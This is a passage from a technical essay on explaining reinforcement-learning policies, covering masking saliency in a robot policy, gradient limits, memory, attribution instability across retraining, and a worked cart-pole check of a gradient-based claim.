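In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used interventions on a much larger policy, π0.5, and compared the results with how well the robot did its job. π0.5 is a network that turns three camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The team fine-tuned it on 18 simulated tasks, then tested it on these and on 23 new ones, such as closing a microwave.

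To score the parts of an image, they ran the policy with 100 random masks. Each mask kept about 30% of the image sharp and blurred the rest. The score of region i is

Sᵢ = 1/(N(1 − p)) · Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ)·‖aₖ − a‖²

where N is the number of masks and p = 0.3 is the chance that a region stays sharp. The number mᵢₖ is 1 if mask k keeps region i sharp and 0 if it blurs it. The original action is a, and aₖ is the action under mask k. The score is thus an estimate of how far the action moves, on average, when the region is blurred along with much of the rest.

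The simulator labels each pixel as part of the robot, part of something the task needs, or irrelevant, such as a wall or a distracting object. The "nuisance mass ratio" is the share of the highest-scoring regions that are irrelevant. The policy tended to do worse on tasks where it relied more on the background. When the ratio was computed from the top 10% of scores, its correlation with the success rate was −0.77 over 41 tasks and five random seeds, with 25 trials each.

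This is promising as a warning sign, but there are reasons to discount the figure somewhat. The researchers tried five cut-offs, and this is the strongest result. It also pools the tasks from training, where the policy succeeded in 59% of trials, with new tasks, where it succeeded in 24%. Part of the correlation could come from that gap, and the researchers report no separate figure for new tasks. A correlation across tasks also doesn't show that reliance on the background causes the failures, since a hard task might produce both.

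The study compares its masking scores with attention weights and the lengths of the network's internal vectors, but not with gradient maps. When Zhang and colleagues altered the background, changes in the masking scores correlated with changes in the action at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for vector lengths. They suggest a score based on derivatives as future work, mainly to save time, because 100 masks take 5.18 seconds while the policy alone takes 0.079 seconds. It is an open question whether the share of a gradient that falls on the background would predict success as well.

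### What happens after the action

The robot study could relate its scores to success because it let the robot finish the task. A gradient stops at the action. For the pole, suppose that gravity and the cart's force change the angle and the angular velocity over the next 0.05 seconds like this:

θ′ = θ + 0.05·ω

ω′ = ω + 0.05·(10θ − 15u)

The constants are round numbers for a pole about a metre long. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0, the score's derivative with respect to the lean is 8, and one step later it is 8 again. It would be natural to expect that 0.01 radians of extra lean now adds 0.08 to the next score. But the extra lean also makes the cart push harder, which changes the next angular velocity:

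dz′/dθ = 8 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.75 × 4.47) = 2.3

The next score rises by only 0.023 because the policy has already begun to correct the lean. If somebody wires the motor backwards, the minus sign becomes a plus and the result is 15.7. The network and its input gradients at each observation are the same in both cases, but with the motor reversed, the cart makes the pole fall instead of balancing it.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things to explain about an agent: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and its predictions of those outcomes. They find that earlier work often confused them. Their 2023 paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, shows that attributing a policy's output to its inputs explains the agent's decisions but not its performance. Attributing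 a value function's output explains a prediction that assumes the agent will keep observing every input. These results concern Shapley values, but gradients have the same limits because they also describe one output of one network. To find out whether the lean sensor matters for balancing, an engineer has to interfere with the sensor and let the cart run.

### Policies with memory

Some policies carry an internal state from one step to the next, so the action depends on earlier observations as well. Suppose the pole policy has no sensor for angular velocity and remembers the previous angle instead:

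z = 8θ_t + 2·(θ_t − θ_{t−1})/0.05

With the memory held fixed, the derivative of the score with respect to the current angle is 8 + 40 = 48, and the derivative with respect to the previous angle is −40. If the pole leans 0.01 radians further at both steps, the score rises by 0.08, but someone who looked only at the gradient for the current observation would expect a rise of 0.48. A policy that takes a stack of frames has the same two opposite gradients, but both appear in its input gradient. With memory, the −40 appears only if backpropagation continues through the stored state to the earlier observation.

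In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) measured input gradients for seven kinds of memory in ten simple games, including one with a cart and pole. They took the gradient of the action values at the end of an episode with respect to every earlier frame, added up the absolute values for each frame, and divided by the total for the episode. Each game has a version in which the current frame shows everything the agent needs. Even in those versions, the gradients were spread over the whole episode for every kind of memory, so a map of the last frame alone would have missed much of what the value estimate was sensitive to.

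These are shares of sensitivity, so they don't show how much the old frames contributed. But the researchers found that unfamiliar observations can contaminate the memory and disturb the policy long afterwards, which suggests the sensitivity has practical effects.

An explanation that follows the gradient through memory still omits the effect of earlier commands if it treats past observations as given. *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (2026) gives the example of a drone that has to infer its velocity from stored positions. In training, gradients can reach the stored information itself, and they can also pass through past observations to the earlier commands that moved the drone to those positions. Memory also complicates experiments, because an agent may retain traces of an earlier intervention. Restoring the same saved memory before each test avoids this.

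### Training the same policy again

Training can produce more than one policy, though people often write about "the" learned policy as if it could produce only one. Suppose the cart has two sensors, s₁ and s₂, that both measure the lean θ. One training run might produce the score 6s₁ + 2s₂ and another 2s₁ + 6s₂. Both scores equal 8θ whenever the sensors agree, so the two policies balance the pole identically. The gradient is larger for s₁ in the first policy and for s₂ in the second, and each ranking is correct for its policy.

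*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no way of ranking inputs can avoid this. It considers three properties of a ranking. A faithful ranking puts one input above another whenever the first is more important in the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of inputs.

To prove this, suppose two inputs have opposite orders of importance in two trained models, as with the two carts. A complete ranking must put one input above the other, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

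The assumption that opposite orders occur is often realistic. If two input features play interchangeable roles in the data and training favours neither, swapping them turns any possible model into another that is equally likely, so each order has a probability of one half, apart from ties. The theorem covers importance averaged over many inputs, such as the mean absolute gradient. Caraker and colleagues also argue that, under an independence assumption, explanations of single inputs are on average at least as unstable as these averages.

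In one study, researchers trained 20 neural networks on a table of 30 measurements of breast tumours and ranked the measurements by their attributions. For 87% of the pairs of measurements, the order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons between networks. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 switched order 40% of the time. The attributions were SHAP values, not gradients. SHAP involves random sampling, but repeating the calculation on a single network made only 11% of pairs unstable. Some of the remaining instability may come from using different test cases for each network. With tree-based models, using the same test cases lowered the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

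Correlation alone does not cause flips. In the tree-based models, two measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance swapped ranks only 2% of the time. Successive frames in a game are also highly correlated, but the newest one usually matters more to the next move, so its rank could well be stable. None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning.

The result doesn't invalidate the explanation of a single deployed policy. If the first sensor fails, the cart that computes 6s₁ + 2s₂ loses three-quarters of its response to the lean, and its owner needs to know that. But it doesn't follow that balancing a pole requires the first sensor more than the second, or that the next training run will produce the same dependence. For such claims, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. In the example, the sensors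 are tied, while the response to the lean is 8 in both policies. Claims about the state of the world can therefore hold after retraining when claims about individual inputs do not, although a new policy's slopes may also differ where the old policy's behaviour never revealed them.

### Checking a claim about the pole policy

At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0, the gradient of the force with respect to the lean is 4.47. Somebody might conclude that the policy has learned to push harder the further the pole leans, and that this keeps the pole upright. In the template of Atrey and colleagues, the lean is X, a response that grows with the lean is R, and an upright pole is B.

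The claim still needs a range and a result that would count against it. The claim here is that, for leans from −0.3 to 0.3 radians, an increase of 0.05 radians to the right raises the force u. A fall in u would count against it. If small effects don't matter, it helps to add a minimum size, because for the falling pole in its saturated state the same increase raises the force by only 0.0005.

Next comes a check that the software computed the right derivative. The finite-difference formula is

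(u(θ + h) − u(θ − h)) / 2h

With h = 0.001, the finite difference is 4.47, which matches the reported gradient. If the software had differentiated with respect to a normalised lean with a spread of 0.05, it would have reported 0.22, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. A much smaller h makes the check less accurate because networks usually compute with about seven digits. At h = 0.000001, rounding can shift the result by roughly 1%.

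A larger step h tests how far from the input the gradient stays accurate, and it is best to test each direction separately. At θ = 0.19, the derivative is 1.39. The average slope is 2.02 over a backward step of 0.05 radians and −0.30 over the same step forward. The two-sided formula averages these to 0.86, which hides the bend at θ = 0.2.

The third step is to change the state of the world. In a simulator, this means placing the pole at a new angle and letting the simulator produce the sensor readings. These are the results for an extra 0.05 radians, with no rotation:

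| Starting lean | Predicted change in force | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +0.013 | +0.020 |
| 0 | +0.400 | +0.380 |
| 0.1 | +0.224 | +0.170 |
| 0.19 | +0.070 | −0.015 |
| 0.3 | −0.061 | −0.072 |

The claim fails at 0.19 and 0.3. Mirroring the cart, as Atrey and colleagues mirrored Breakout, shows the same fault. If the policy treats both sides alike, opposite leans should produce equal and opposite forces. Leans of 0.1 and −0.1 do, producing 0.664 and −0.664, but leans of 0.3 and −0.3 produce 0.834 and −0.984.

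B needs a separate test in which the cart keeps running. In the earlier simple model of gravity and force, a pole released at 0.3 radians returns to below 0.1 within half a second, but one released at 0.6 radians falls over. The policy balances the pole from 0.3 radians even though its push no longer grows with the lean there, so success at the task would have been poor evidence for R.

Finally, the test has to cover many observations. If the starting leans are spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.3, the force rises in 81% of cases, and the gradient's sign correctly predicts the direction of the change in 97%. A general claim that the force rises would therefore be wrong in about a fifth of cases, even though the gradient's sign is nearly always right.

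The choice of observations matters as much as their number. If the lean in normal operation is normally distributed around zero with a spread of, say, 0.05 radians, only about one observation in 8,000 falls where the claim fails, and a recording of 1,000 steps would probably contain none. Successive steps are also so similar that they count for far fewer than 1,000 independent tests. If 300 independent observations include no failure, a failure rate of 1% or more is unlikely, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This conclusion holds only for the kind of situation the observations came from.

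We can claim only that, for this set of weights and for leans between −0.3 and 0.18 radians, leaning 0.05 radians further right raises the force.
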